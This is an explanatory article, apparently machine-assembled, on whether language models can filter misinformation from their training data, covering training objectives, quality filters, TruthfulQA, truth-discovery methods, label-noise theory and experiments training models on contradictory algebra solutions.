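# Can an AI that recognises low-quality human input resist misinformation in its training data?

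## What it would mean for an AI to filter out misinformation

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what would plausibly come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train them on enormous collections of human writing, much of it from the public web, which contains encyclopedias and court records but also quack cures, propaganda and honest mistakes. Some of the training data is therefore misinformation, meaning false or misleading claims presented as true, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

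A capable model can often tell a careful article from a junk page. If it also learned from the article and discounted the junk, the falsehoods in its training data might do little harm. Whether this happens depends on how the learning works. An example of such a falsehood is the common belief that Sydney, Australia's largest city, is the capital, which is actually Canberra.

### How a language model learns from text

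Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The developer feeds in documents, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training procedure computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. If a document contains "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1, and a model that gave it 0.1 gets about 2.3. The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the penalty.

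If the document instead continues with "Sydney", the same arithmetic makes "Sydney" more likely next time. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that statements in pretraining data aren't labelled true or false; the model gets only examples of fluent language to approximate. If both continuations appear in the data, the model tends to give each a probability in proportion to how often it occurs, which is known as frequency matching.

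But context changes the guess. If "Sydney" appears as Australia's capital mostly in sloppy forum posts and "Canberra" mostly in reference works, a model lowers its penalty by picking up cues about which sort of document it is in. Training a model to predict text therefore rewards a kind of source recognition, but it also rewards reproducing the mistake whenever the text looks like a forum post.

Post-training is the later work that turns this text predictor into an assistant, using example answers, ratings or checkable tasks. This stage can reward truth, because a rater who knows some geography will mark "Sydney" down. But it uses far less data than pretraining. For Olmo 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training,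 less than one per cent as much. That is too little to correct the pretraining errors one at a time, so any gain in truthfulness has to generalise from the corrections that people do make. To some extent it does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's explanation, cites evidence that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

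Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which software fetches documents, often by web search, and gives them to the model along with the user's question. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, but it opens a second route for misinformation, since a page can affect an answer within hours of being written.

### A chain of three steps

The hope that a discerning model will resist misinformation depends on three claims: that the model recognises poor material, that it gives this material less weight, and that its answers are less often false as a result. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold, so showing that a model recognises poor material does not show that it gives that material less weight or that its answers are more often true.

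Recognition fails when a false document looks sound, such as a polished travel feature that calls Sydney the capital of Australia. Weighting fails when the ability to recognise a bad document plays no part in learning from it. A finished chatbot might well flag the travel feature's mistake if asked to review the piece, but the pretraining that produced the chatbot applied the same penalty formula to that feature as to everything else. The last link can also fail, because a developer might remove every page that looks like junk when those pages rarely mentioned Australia and the error remains in the respectable ones.

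Any filter would also be limited, because models produce falsehoods that they didn't learn from false text. Kalai and colleagues prove this for base models, which have only been pretrained, even when the training text contains no errors. They use the model to classify statements, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability and as an error otherwise. They then test this classifier on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. The rate at which the model generates errors must be at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus correction terms that are small when the model fits its training text well and when plausible errors far outnumber valid statements. A model that recognises errors poorly must therefore produce some false output, but perfect recognition wouldn't guarantee true output, because the bound would then only require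 an error rate of at least zero.

The paper's standard example is birthdays, because no pattern connects a person to a date. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. A false answer therefore doesn't prove that the training data was false. The paper lists copied errors as a separate cause, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", but doesn't analyse them formally.

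Filtering can happen in three places, and the travel feature meets a different obstacle in each.

Before training, developers run a quality filter, which is a rule or trained classifier that decides which documents enter the corpus. If the filter drops the travel feature, the model can't learn from it. But the filter has to use little enough compute to run on an immense number of pages, and it usually judges each page without checking it against the others.

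Filtering during training means keeping the document but making it count for less. Developers can do this by lowering its weight or labelling its source. A model might also learn to do this without their help. It would learn to predict "Sydney" as Australia's capital in careless travel writing without internalising the claim, meaning that it would not treat the claim as true when answering related questions. If asked where an ambassador to Australia would live, the model would still answer Canberra.

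When the fully trained model answers, it can use all its ability to judge claims, which is more than any filter that uses little compute has. By then, however, the false claim is already in its parameters, or retrieval has just added the travel feature to its context as evidence.

### Low quality and falsehood

"Poor material" can mean low-quality text or false text. Low-quality text scores badly on form or usefulness because it is garbled, repetitive or sensational, but it may still be true. A false text can be well written and enjoyable to read, so it may not score badly at all.

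| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Well written | An encyclopedia entry that names Canberra as the capital | A polished travel feature that names Sydney |
| Badly written | A misspelt forum post: "its canberra you muppets" | A spam page that repeats "Sydney capital hotels cheap" forty times |

A quality filter separates the rows of this table, well-written text from badly written text, but resisting misinformation requires separating the columns, true from false. The filter helps only to the extent that badly written text also tends to be false. It also discards the text in the lower left corner, which is badly written but true, such as a post by the one forum user who had the right answer.

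*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) measured how closely quality scores track factual accuracy for the filter used on the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. OpenAI had built a classifier to tell books, Wikipedia and popular web articles from random pages of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers rebuilt it from the published description and scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets rated low. They found no significant difference between the two sets of scores. The ratings belong to outlets rather than articles, and unreliable outlets print plenty of true stories, so some overlap was to be expected. But a filter that tracked truth even loosely should still have shown a gap.

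The classifier tracked genre. Among opinion pieces from American high-school newspapers, longer pieces and those about Trump and the presidential election scored higher, while those that used "I" and "you" scored lower. In essays from an English-language exam, the set topic predicted the classifier's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored very high, and essays on group travel scored low. A long third-person article that wrongly described Sydney as Australia's capital would probably have passed.

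Newer uses of the word "quality" mean something different again. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an extra training stage after pretraining, which used 100 billion "high-quality tokens" to improve the model's fundamental capabilities. Nearly a fifth of these tokens, at least, came from synthetic mathematics. Improving capabilities is a reasonable aim for training data, but adding these tokens doesn't change the claims about Australia in the rest of the corpus.

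### TruthfulQA and the imitative falsehood

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) provided the standard vocabulary for the worry that models pick up human errors, and for years it was the standard test. Lin, Hilton and Evans distinguished two reasons why a model might give a false answer. The first is that it has not learned well enough, which better learning would fix. For example, when they asked GPT-3 to multiply 1,241 by 123, it answered 14,812, but the product is 152,643. The second is that the false answer has high likelihood on the training distribution, so the model gives it because it has learned its text well. They call this an imitative falsehood. If enough of the text calls Sydney the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is an imitative falsehood. Larger models fit their training text more closely, so they expected errors like the multiplication to decrease with size and imitative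 falsehoods to increase.

To test this, they wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters, and discarded those it consistently got right. That left 437 questions. They used what they had learned to write 380 more without testing them on the model first, for a total of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, conspiracies and fiction. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" qualified, and they scored informativeness separately.

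The best GPT-3 set-up answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for the human baseline, a single participant with internet access. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, at 21% against 87%. Larger models were also less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, an open counterpart to GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave the true but uninformative answer that you smash a mirror.

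TruthfulQA selected questions that GPT-3 failed, so the model may have been tripped up by odd phrasing. The paper gives three pieces of evidence against this. GPT-Neo/J also did worse as it got larger, although no questions were selected against it. Larger models did better when one to three words in a question were changed to turn it into ordinary trivia with the same form. Rewording the original questions barely changed the scores. The paper grants that subtler weaknesses, related to meaning rather than form, are harder to rule out. It recommends relying less on scale and more on fine-tuning for truthfulness, which it suggests could be combined with retrieval if models can avoid unreliable sources.

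The finding about size is dated. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), two of whom co-wrote the original paper, reported in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the downward trend no longer held, even for base models. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared 63 base models from 16 families and found that in most families scores fell with size among the small models and rose with size among the larger ones. The turning point ranged from 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters. Two families with heavily curated training data, Phi and Qwen3, showed no early decline.

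That last result is weak evidence that cleaner text makes models more truthful, because the families differ in more than their data. Amin concedes this about the successive generations of Qwen. A turning point of a few billion parameters also does not fit easily with the poor performance of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was not in the comparison.

Evans and colleagues note that base models score well below chat models of similar general ability on TruthfulQA, so much of the improvement in chatbots probably came from people correcting the models after pretraining. A high score therefore cannot show whether a model discounted the myths during pretraining or absorbed them and was corrected later.

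High scores are now routine. *KatotohananQA* (Nery, Catignas and Tiam-Lee, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored between 97% and 98% on a two-choice version of the test in English, and stronger models have come out since. These scores are not directly comparable with the 58% from 2021, because models then had to compose an answer, while random guessing on the two-choice version would score 50%. The paper also reports results for a Filipino translation of the questions. GPT-5 scored the same as in English, but DeepSeek V3 fell from 85% to 57%, not far above chance. Weak comprehension of Filipino may explain part of that drop, but a model that rejects a myth in English evidently won't necessarily reject it in every language.

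The test has other problems besides having become easy. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of multiple-choice tests, found that 47% of the TruthfulQA questions it sampled were on the open web, where they can end up in training data along with their answers. Evans and colleagues observe that developers may use the test, or questions like it, as a target in post-training. The wording of the answers in the two-choice version also gives some of them away. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple classifier to six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. It picked out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. Negation was the main clue, because the right answer to a question about a myth often begins with "No".

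It is less clear whether real models rely on such cues. *BenchMarker* reports that removing the questions with online copies or shortcuts did not change how the models ranked across the twelve tests it audited. When models did well on TruthfulQA using only the answer choices, they had mostly inferred the question, which requires some knowledge of the myth.

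## Theory: when truth can be recovered from mixed sources

When training pages contradict each other, the pretraining penalty determines what an ideal learner would predict, and truth plays no part in it.

### What the training objective rewards

Suppose many pages contain the words "The capital of Australia is". A share q of them continue with "Sydney" and the rest with "Canberra". If a model gives "Sydney" the probability x and "Canberra" the remainder, its average penalty over these pages is

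−q log x − (1 − q) log(1 − x)

The slope of this curve is −q/x + (1 − q)/(1 − x), which equals zero only when x = q. The penalty is therefore lowest when the model gives the myth a probability equal to the share of pages that state it. If 30% of the pages say Sydney, a model that gives Sydney 30% has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gave Sydney only 1% would be closer to the truth, but its average penalty would be 1.39, and further training would push it back towards 30%.

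Kalai and colleagues explain why real pretraining should come close to this ideal. If a base model's probabilities were consistently too high or too low, rescaling them would reduce the penalty, and a large network can easily learn to do this. Post-training uses other rewards, so a finished chatbot's probabilities can differ from the frequencies in its corpus.

The answer a user sees also depends on how the software chooses among the model's probabilities. If it samples in proportion to them, it repeats the myth in three answers out of ten. If it always picks the most likely answer, it never repeats the myth. A setting called temperature allows results in between. At a temperature of 0.5, the software in effect squares each probability and rescales, so the myth appears in about 16% of answers.

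But the 30% is an average over different kinds of page. Suppose 60% of the pages are reference works and 40% are forum posts, and that 10% of the reference works and 60% of the forum posts say Sydney. A model that recognises the difference gives Sydney a probability of 10% after a prompt that reads like an encyclopedia and 60% after one that reads like a forum post. If it always picks the most likely answer, it will repeat the myth after every forum-like prompt.

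*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves theorems about the difference between sampling from a model and picking its most likely answer. In its set-up, several experts answer questions, and each expert is equally likely to answer any given question. The model with the lowest penalty is then the average of the experts, so samples from it cannot score better than the best expert. Picking the most likely answer amounts to a majority vote among the experts, which can score better than any one of them.

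They tested this on chess by training models with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, using only players below a certain rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the vote removes many of the blunders. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players. The researchers suspect these players' errors were too similar, and they did find less variety in the stronger group's moves.

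### Majorities and copies

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 describes when a majority is likely to be right. It assumes that voters choose between two answers and that each voter is independently right with the same probability p. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty if p is above one half and falls towards zero if p is below one half.

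The reason is that two extra sources can change the outcome only when a single vote separates the sides. They correct a wrong majority if both are right, and overturn a right one if both are wrong. When each source is right 60% of the time, the correction is one and a half times as likely as the overturning. These gains accumulate as sources are added. A single source is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of three 65%, of eleven 75%, and of 101 about 98%. If each source is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

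Copying quickly destroys this result. If 20 of the 101 pages that are each right 60% of the time copy one other page, the majority is right only about 71% of the time. If 40 pages copy it, the figure falls to 60%, the same as for a single page. When the copied page is wrong, it and its copies form a bloc of 41 wrong answers, and the 60 independent pages almost never produce the 51 right answers needed for a majority. Frequency matching counts every copy as a separate vote. Developers remove many duplicates from their corpora, but an article that retells a wrong press release in new words still looks like an independent source.

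Shared mistakes can reveal that one source copied another. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao et al., 2015) describes methods that look for sources with many errors in common, since independent sources seldom make the same ones. Agreement on true claims is weak evidence of copying, because accurate sources agree even when they are independent. These methods therefore struggle to detect copies of a good source.

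### Weighting sources by reliability

When sources differ in reliability, a plain majority is no longer the best rule for choosing between two answers that start at even odds. A source that is right with probability p is p/(1 − p) times as likely to name the true answer as the false one, so its vote multiplies the odds of the answer it names by that amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives each source a vote of weight log(p/(1 − p)). Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors in this setting, as Berend and Kontorovich recount in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013).

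A source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of its answer by 9, and one that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. Five independent 60% sources that agree multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so a single 90% source that disagrees outweighs them, though its answer then has only a 54% chance of being true. Six multiply the odds by about 11.4 and outweigh the 90% source. A source that is right half the time has zero weight, and one that is right 40% of the time has negative weight, so its support for an answer makes that answer less likely.

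The rule assumes that both answers are equally likely beforehand and that the sources err independently. Berend and Kontorovich consider only the independence assumption truly restrictive, because the starting odds are easy to estimate from data.

Truth is easier to recover when mistaken sources tend to give different wrong answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) uses the same weights to combine answers from several language models, and its proof covers questions with K possible answers. If a source is right with probability p, and equally likely to give any of the wrong answers when it is mistaken, its weight is log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). With ten possible answers, a source that is right only 40% of the time is still six times as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one.

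All this assumes that p is known. If a source has passed all three of its checks, its estimated reliability is 100% and the formula gives it infinite weight. For cases with few checks, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a gentler weight, the estimated reliability minus one half. This avoids infinite weights but greatly undervalues excellent sources. A 90% source now outweighs three 60% sources but only ties with four.

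### Learning reliability from agreement

In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate sources' reliability without an answer key, originally for conflicting records of patients' answers. Their procedure starts with provisional answers, scores each source against them, and derives new answers by weighting the sources according to their scores. It repeats the scoring and weighting until the results settle. According to *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018), the procedure finds only a locally best solution, so poor provisional answers can lead to a poor result. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies its key assumption as the idea that, given the true answer, one source's response carries no information about another's.

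It may seem odd that agreement alone can reveal who is right. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, give a short derivation for yes-or-no questions. Put each source's reliability on a scale from −1, always wrong, to 1, always right, by taking a = 2p − 1. If sources A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, they score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. For independent sources, the rate of agreement on the same scale is the product of the two scores:

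- A and B: 0.48, or agreement on 74% of questions
- A and C: 0.16, or 58%
- B and C: 0.12, or 56%

An observer who sees only the rates of agreement can compute 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, which is A's score, and the other two scores can be calculated from it.

But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. Three sources that are right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time would agree with each other at the same rates. Fu and colleagues can solve the equations only "up to sign", so they choose the sign by assuming that sources are better than random on average.

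Database researchers call the wider family of such methods truth discovery. Li and colleagues describe a circular principle in which sources that often provide true information are rated highly reliable, and information from reliable sources is treated as true. They illustrate it with three sources on the birthplaces of six politicians.

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
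| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

A majority vote among the sources gives Kenya as Obama's birthplace and produces a tie for Gandhi's. The survey lists the correct places, Hawaii for Obama and Porbandar for Gandhi, as the result of truth discovery, because source 2 deserves more trust.

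The agreement in this table can't produce that result. Sources 2 and 3 agree with each other on Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt. Source 1 agrees with source 2 only on Washington, and with source 3 only on Obama. Sources 2 and 3 therefore have the same record of agreement, so a method that starts with equal weights can't separate them. One outside fact is enough to break the tie. If we leave out Gandhi, fix Obama's birthplace as Hawaii and use the majority answers for the others, source 2 scores five out of five, source 3 scores three and source 1 scores one. A vote weighted by these scores gives Virginia for Washington and Porbandar for Gandhi, as in the survey.

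Li and colleagues acknowledge that most truth-discovery methods begin by trusting all sources equally, so the results may depend on the majority of sources being good. In one task they cite, in which 18 systems extracted facts from text, 62% of the true responses came from only one or two of the systems. They report that even a small set of known answers can improve the results. Most methods also assume that a source is equally reliable on every subject, which is doubtful for a website that covers both football and vaccines.

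A language model might well learn something like these reliability scores. Truth discovery uses such scores to choose between sources, but pretraining rewards the model for using them to imitate each source.

### Two stories that each hold together

Suppose half of the pages about Australia correctly put the capital, Parliament and the embassies in Canberra, while the other half consistently put them in Sydney. Each half agrees with itself and contradicts the other. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" leaves every pattern of agreement unchanged, so no method that uses only those patterns can tell which half is right. The errors in the Sydney pages are coherent, meaning that they follow one story and support each other. Random errors would have contradicted each other, which would have made them detectable. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*,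 found a matching contrast between coherent and random errors when training small language models.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, make the same point about statistical estimates. If half the data are fake and look just like the real half except that their average is shifted, nothing in the data shows which average is right. They therefore aim instead for a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is accurate. This is often possible even when real data are a small minority, because fake data can shift an estimate a lot only if they differ enough from the real data to form a separate cluster.

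Choosing from the list requires verified data, but only a little. The number of verified points needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, because a good check can rule out about half of those that remain. A thousand candidates would need roughly ten checks. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) shows that a learner with access to a trusted source can find a simple threshold rule even when most of the people labelling the data are hostile. However, checking can't make the candidates more accurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only roughly accurate candidates, so the final choice was only roughly accurate too.

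Different claims need different checks. A calculation settles a disputed product, a proof settles a theorem, and a visit to Canberra settles where Australia's Parliament sits. A capable model can do some of this checking itself. For example, it can multiply 1,241 by 123 no matter how many pages misprint the result. But it can't derive Gandhi's birthplace, so for facts like that it depends on answers that somebody has verified, including those that raters supply in post-training. The raters' answers help only if the raters don't believe the false claim themselves.

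A model's internal representation of truth might serve as the check, if researchers could read it from the network. Contrast-consistent search tries to find it by requiring that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, and that one of the two be close to one. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can pass this test perfectly. For example, a detector could pass by tracking whether a question mentions a banana.

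The theorem doesn't show which feature the method will find in practice, so the paper also reports experiments. In one, the language model Chinchilla received film reviews, each with a randomly assigned opinion from a character called Alice. The method accurately recovered Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. Somebody who is wrong can also have logically consistent beliefs, so consistency doesn't single out the truth.

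### Random, systematic and malicious errors

Learning theory calls wrong answers in training data label noise. The mildest kind is random noise, where each answer to a yes-or-no question has the same probability, below one half, of being wrong, whatever the question. The true answer is then still the most likely one, but the learner needs more data to find it. An error rate of η reduces the true answer's lead over the false one from 1 to 1 − 2η. Chance fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so the number required grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². Learning with 30% errors takes about six times as many examples as learning with almost none, and learning with 45% errors takes a hundred times as many.

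When there are many possible answers, a model can learn the right one despite far more noise. Zhang and colleagues consider an expert who gives the best answer except when, with some fixed probability, he picks one at random. They prove that a model trained on this expert's answers can outperform him when sampled at low temperature, as long as that probability is below 100%. If he picks at random 90% of the time from a list of 100 answers, he still gives the right one in 10.9% of cases and each wrong one in only 0.9%.

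Systematic noise depends on the question. Someone who assumes that a country's largest city is its capital will be right about France and Japan but wrong about Australia, Canada and Turkey. If many people make this assumption, errors may be rare across all countries but still be the majority for Australia. More data of the same kind will then make the learner more confident that the capital is Sydney. A low overall error rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the learner will be right about any particular claim. The learner needs an error rate below one half on each question separately, a condition that theorists call Massart noise.

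With malicious noise, an opponent chooses the errors. Charikar and colleagues' results still hold because they assume nothing about the bad data. But they concern quantities that depend on all the real data, such as an average. An opponent who wants to change one obscure fact only has to outnumber the pages about that fact, and there may be as few as five.

### Why capacity helps with odd text but not with wrong answers

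Some bad data may do no harm even without a filter, because a large enough model can learn it separately from the good data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses a small mathematical model of this to explain why the larger models in its experiments eventually did better without filters.

In the model, the training data mix k tasks, such as predicting normal prose and predicting junk, and task i occurs with probability pᵢ. Each input is a list of numbers x, which its task turns into an output y by a simple linear rule, plus random noise. Crucially, inputs from different tasks are orthogonal, meaning that they occupy separate directions, so the task can always be identified from the input. The learner has to handle all the tasks with a single matrix of rank r. The rank is the number of independent patterns the matrix can hold, and it represents the learner's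 capacity.

Their Proposition 7.1 gives the lowest average squared error such a learner can reach. This is the unavoidable noise plus the sum of σⱼ² for all j above r, where σ₁, σ₂, … measure the strength of the patterns in the mixed data, from strongest to weakest. The learner keeps the r strongest patterns and loses the rest. Once r reaches the number of patterns, the only error left is the unavoidable noise.

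Suppose 20% of the data is good text and 80% is junk, with rules of equal size and unrelated outputs. The squared strengths are then 0.2 and 0.8. A learner of rank 1 can fit only one pattern, so it learns the junk and misses the good text, while a learner of rank 2 learns both perfectly. Mohri and colleagues add that ordinary gradient-based training finds this solution when the rank is at least k. The result is exact only for linear models with unlimited data, so for large language models it is an analogy.

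The orthogonality condition also limits the result. A page of scrambled words or random characters looks different from a normal question, and a large model can store what it learns there without affecting its answers elsewhere. But a fluent page that gives Sydney as Australia's capital has the same input as one that gives Canberra, and differs only in its output. No amount of capacity can separate two tasks whose inputs are identical, so the learner with the lowest penalty again matches frequencies. Mohri and colleagues make the same distinction, and expect a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" to learn the wrong capital.

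Many real cases fall in between. If the false pages share a style, a large model can separate them from the true pages, and the damage then depends on which style the user's question resembles. A neutral question is less protected because it contains no cue linking it to either group.

A second result in the paper assumes that a model answers a question by taking a vote among similar training examples, with closer examples counting for more. Under this assumption, filtering improves the answer only if the filter keeps a smaller share of the wrong examples than of the right ones. Suppose 70% of the relevant pages say Canberra and the rest say Sydney. A filter that keeps 40% of the Canberra pages and 20% of the Sydney pages raises Canberra's share to 82%. One that keeps 20% of both leaves Canberra's share at 70%, even though it discards four fifths of the text. If a filter favours polished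 travel features over misspelt but correct forum posts, and keeps 50% of the Sydney pages but only 30% of the Canberra pages, Canberra's share drops to 58%.

### What the theorems leave open about real corpora

The outcome for a given claim depends on how many pages state it, how many contradict it, and how many of either kind are copies, and none of these results includes those numbers. Mohri and colleagues made a rough count for some textbook facts. They searched Common Crawl for pages with keywords from exam questions and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported the correct answer. They found an average of 2.8 supporting pages and 0.23 refuting ones for medical genetics, and 5.89 and none for world religions. These figures are encouraging, but the subjects they chose had very rare keywords, and few people have a motive to misstate such facts or habitually get them wrong. We therefore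 can't assume similar figures for popular myths or contested politics.

A full count would require knowing in advance whether each claim is true. Even for tidy databases, researchers usually have verified answers for less than 10% of the entries, according to *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014).

The mathematics also leaves out most of what happens inside a network. The voting model needs a measure of which training examples count as similar to a question, and no theorem provides one for a real language model. Theory therefore leaves open whether a model trained on a thousand travel features that call Sydney the capital of Australia would also answer "Sydney" when asked where to send an ambassador.

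## Models trained from scratch on contradictory data

The theorems describe an ideal learner. A real network only approximates one, so it might favour true statements even where the penalty does not. To test this, researchers train models from scratch on text in which they placed every falsehood themselves.

### Correct algebra against random and coherent errors

Krestnikov generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears in the training data twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and arrives at 2x + 15.

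In one corpus, the errors in the wrong solutions are random. A plausible slip might give 2x + 11, and the next problem contains an unrelated slip. In another corpus, the errors are coherent, because the solutions to all problems of the same type follow the same false rule. If that rule turns a(b + c) into ab + c, the answer here is 2x + 5, and all the other brackets in the corpus go wrong in the same way.

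Random errors and a consistent false rule should affect a model differently because prediction is closely related to compression. A model that predicts a text well can also store it in few bits. Correct algebra takes few bits because a handful of rules generate all the answers. Random errors follow no rule, so each must be stored separately. A single false rule is about as short as the true one, so compression should favour neither.

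The latest version of the paper compares the probability the model gives to the correct answer with the total probability it gives to every wrong answer the error generator could have produced for that problem. Half the solutions in the corpus are correct, so frequency matching would give the correct answer exactly 50% of the combined probability. A higher share shows a bias towards the correct answer that its frequency doesn't explain.

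The correct answer's share was 59.0% against random errors in models with 86 million parameters. A second corpus, in which each problem appears only once, with either a right or a wrong solution, gave 59.4%. The table also includes the pairwise test from the first version of the paper, which counts how often a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong solution.

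| Parameters | Pairwise test, problems appear twice | Correct share, problems appear twice | Correct share, problems appear once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 50.2% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 57.6% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 59.4% |

Small models can have low shares in the third column without favouring errors, because a model that can't do the algebra spreads its probability over many wrong answers, whatever its training data. When Krestnikov trained models on a corpus with no false solutions, the smallest gave the correct answers a share of only 64%, while the largest gave them 99.7%.

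A lean of nine points raises a model's average penalty in training very little. If we classify answers only as right or wrong, the penalty is 0.693 when the model exactly matches their frequencies in the data, and 0.710 at a share of 59%. Further training would therefore counteract the lean only weakly.

The lean was less dependable on problems that the models hadn't seen in training. Models built like GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, stayed below 50% at sizes up to 202 million parameters, and the 51.2% result for one with 413 million was inconclusive. Two models with the newer Qwen3 design, at 418 and 474 million parameters, reached 56.8% and 54.9%.

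The lean toward correct answers disappeared when the false answers followed one coherent rule. The correct answer's share was between 43.5% and 48.8% when each problem appeared twice, and between 47.3% and 50.1% when it appeared once. Part of the small shortfall from 50% comes from length, because the false solutions were slightly shorter and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the share was 46.7% to 49.3% for problems that appeared twice and 49.3% to 49.9% for those that appeared once.

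The one exception was the simplest in a series of corpora that Krestnikov built with false answers that took progressively longer to describe. It used a single false rule, yet the correct answer's share was about 63% in the two smallest models and 55.6% in the largest. A model can therefore favour the truth over a falsehood that is consistent and equally common. But the advantage shrank as the models grew, so this result gives no reason to expect larger models to do better.

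### Why the pairwise test exaggerates

At 86 million parameters, the pairwise score is about four times as far above 50% as the correct answer's share is. The difference arises because random errors split the remaining probability among many wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 2x + 15, a probability of 50% and divides the rest evenly among ten wrong answers. It matches frequencies exactly and has no preference for the truth, but it scores 100% because the correct answer is more probable than each wrong one, which has only 5%.

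The most striking result of the first version disappeared under the new measure. In that experiment, Krestnikov gave each type of problem several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. The correct solution won 47% of the pairs with one false rule and 78% with two, as if the false rules had cancelled each other out. Under the new measure, the correct answer's share was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten.

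The paper now treats this experiment as a negative control and withdraws the claim that the preference for truth grows as falsehoods become harder to compress. It also drops the claim that built-in checks work less well in larger models, because the pairwise test alone could have produced that trend. The title still mentions compression, but the paper presents it as only one interpretation of the contrast between random and coherent errors.

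Suppose half of the pages about an event tell the truth and the other half are split between two conspiracy theories. The corrected results give no reason to expect a model to put more than half of its probability on the truth. The truth would still be the most likely single answer, so a chatbot that always picks the most likely answer would give it.

The pairwise test therefore measures preference poorly but is a reasonable guide to what such a chatbot would write. Models with 86 million parameters wrote solutions to 500 test problems, always choosing the most likely next token. Those trained with random errors got 53% right, and those trained with coherent errors got 36%. Frequency matching could produce this gap without any preference for truth, just as a majority vote removed the scattered blunders of weak chess players.

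### Errors that a model can predict

In a further experiment, Krestnikov made false answers to multiplication problems by adding one of ten fixed amounts to the correct product. A single digit determined which amount was added, so a model can learn to predict the errors even though they look scattered.

In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share fell to between 43% and 45%. When the choice depended on two or three digits, the models learned the pattern less well and the share returned to about 50%. This suggests that errors lower the correct answer's share when a model can predict them, even if they don't all look alike.

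It doesn't show that the models preferred the false answers. The correct answer still got more probability than the false answer the pattern selected, with 64% to 72% between the two. The total may have fallen below 50% only because these models were less sure of the right product. The corpora also contained different problems, which may have differed in difficulty.

### When falsehoods outnumber the truth

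A myth can be far more common than its correction. Krestnikov tested unequal proportions of correct and false solutions for the coherent false rule, using the smallest model. When 60% of the training solutions were false, the model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs. This rose to 85% of pairs when 70% were false, and to 90% when 80% were false.

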